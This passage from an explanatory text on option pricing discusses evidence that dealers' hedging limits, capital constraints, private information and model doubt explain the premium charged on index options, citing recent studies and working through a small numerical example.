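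A correlation between demand and price has more than one possible cause. When customers want more insurance, the price rises and dealers sell more options. The price also rises when dealers become less willing to sell, but then they sell fewer. Hui Chen, Scott Joslin and Sophie Ni (2019) found a negative correlation in a later period, and models with risk-averse dealers can produce either sign. Jacobs, Mai and Pederzoli separate the two kinds of change in *Identifying Demand Curves in Index Option Markets* by the directions in which they move prices and quantities. They find that neither dealers nor their customers will trade unlimited amounts at a fixed price, which is evidence against perfect replication in this market. Option prices still react less to demand than stock prices do in existing estimates.

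*Intermediary Option Pricing* (Terstegge, 2025) provides probably the best evidence that hedging problems cause the charge. Buyers of S&P 500 options who hedge daily with the index have lost about 0.5% a day on average, mostly overnight and over weekends, when dealers can't easily adjust their hedges. Around 2006, weeknight trading in stocks and index futures grew sharply, while markets stayed closed on weekends. Terstegge compared returns from Monday's close to Friday's with weekend returns from 1996 to 2023, and found that weekday losses became much smaller relative to weekend losses after the change. The effect was strongest for short-dated puts that pay only if the index falls a long way, which are also the options that dealers tend to be short.

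The size of dealers' exposure makes the explanation plausible. Terstegge estimated their positions from 2011 to 2023 and calculated that a 10% overnight fall in the index would cost them about twice the value of their options if they didn't adjust their hedges. To adjust, they would have to sell about $8 billion of stock, while the main futures contract trades less than $1 billion an hour for most of the night. The weekend comparison rules out changes that affected all days equally, but not another change that affected only weeknights, such as customers learning to value overnight risk more accurately.

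The charge also appears to have shrunk. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, measure the average returns of index options after allowing for their exposure to the market. These returns were strongly negative in earlier decades but have been indistinguishable from zero since about 2010. They also replicate options by trading only the market itself, with data back to 1926. After the same adjustment, the replicated options never had significantly negative returns. They conclude that ordinary stock investors didn't pay a high price to avoid crashes, and that the premium came from dealers' risk and trading frictions.

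If they are right, a calibrated price still includes dealers' risk aversion. A bank that fits its pricing measure to option quotes from the 1990s includes the charge that other dealers put into those quotes. *Unhedgeable Risks and their Relation to Pricing Kernels Implicit in Options* (Ober, 2025) models a market where dealers are net sellers. The pricing measure there gives extra weight to large moves in both directions, as the seller's worst-case probabilities did in the three-outcome market. This is mainly because the dealers can't hedge jumps.

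Terstegge partly disagrees with Dew-Becker and Giglio about how much risk dealers still carry. Dew-Becker and Giglio measure how dealers' hedges respond to small moves in the index, and find that dealers' exposure went from consistently negative to zero or positive after the financial crisis. Terstegge gets a similar figure at current index levels, but a large negative one when assuming the index has already fallen by 10%. Dealers may therefore have little exposure to ordinary daily moves and a lot to a crash, and a sample with few crashes is weak evidence of whether they charge enough for that crash risk.

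Dealers also hedge differently from the trader in the theory. Hu, Kirilova and colleagues (2025), in *Options Market Makers*, studied the accounts of 43 market makers in Korean index options and found that only four consistently hedged with the underlying index. The rest reduced their risk mainly by trading out of positions within minutes, and the group made money on 74% of days. A holding time of minutes makes T - t tiny in the reservation price formula, so the charge almost disappears. A single dealer can reduce risk this way, but dealers as a group can't trade away a position that customers don't want to take back.

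### Private information, capital and doubt

A dealer who doesn't mind risk may still raise the price after a customer buys, because the customer may know something the dealer doesn't. *Order Flow and Expected Option Returns* (Muravyev, 2016) separates this effect from the charge for inventory by comparing how quotes change for the dealer who receives a trade and for other dealers quoting the same option. All of them can learn from the trade, but only the receiving dealer's inventory changes. Muravyev finds that both effects are large and the inventory effect is larger, and estimates that order imbalances due to inventory risk affect option prices five times as much as earlier work had found.

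Limited capital is harder to distinguish from exponential utility. Suppose a risk-neutral dealer earns d per contract above the expected payoff but may not let the standard deviation of the position exceed L. The dealer sells L/ε contracts, as many as an exponential dealer with γ = d/(Lε), so a single price and quantity cannot distinguish the two. After a loss, however, the limit tightens and the charge rises, whereas a fixed γ does not change. *Residual Supply and the Price of Risk Absorption* (2026) similarly predicts that the same unsold inventory should cost more when the capacity to bear risk is scarce. Evidence for this would count against a fixed γ, but not against a model in which the desk raises γ after losing capital.

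Dealers may also charge more because they don't trust their model. Doubt modeled as an entropy penalty is equivalent to exponential utility, so prices can't be used to distinguish the two. Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, studies a stricter kind of doubt, in which the investor treats every model within a fixed relative entropy c of their own as plausible and prepares for the worst one. They stop holding risky assets when c reaches the relative entropy of Q^E, because the plausible models then include a pricing measure, under which no risky position is expected to earn more than cash. This threshold is the same for every smooth, increasing and strictly concave utility function.

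Below the threshold, an investor with logarithmic utility acts exactly like one with no doubt but higher relative risk aversion. In the Black-Scholes model with an uncertain average return, the equivalent relative risk aversion is τ/(τ - z), where τ is the average excess return divided by its standard error and z is the number of standard errors the investor allows for. For US stocks from 1926 to 2026, τ is about 4.5, so doubt over a 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) raises relative risk aversion from 1 to 1.76. With the same average return and volatility but fewer than 19 years of data, the investor would hold no stock.

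Aboussalah applies this to the VIX, an index of volatility calculated from S&P 500 option prices. Using returns since 1990, the average VIX implies a price 60% above the highest that such an investor could justify while still holding stock. The excess is 17% with a model matched to daily volatility, which is borderline statistically significant, and 13% with a century of returns, which is not significant. So doubt alone can't explain option prices on the first estimate, but it nearly can on the other two. A dealer who specialises in options needn't hold stock for the long run, and could have more doubt than this investor.

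A researcher could use small orders to separate the two explanations. In the three-outcome market with equal probabilities, the stock earns nothing on average, so the threshold is zero. An investor with c = 0.01 won't trade the call at any price between about $8.98 and $10.98, however small the order. With exponential utility, the buyer's and seller's prices both approach $10 as the order shrinks. The researcher would first have to remove the fixed costs of trading, which also keep the two prices apart for small orders.
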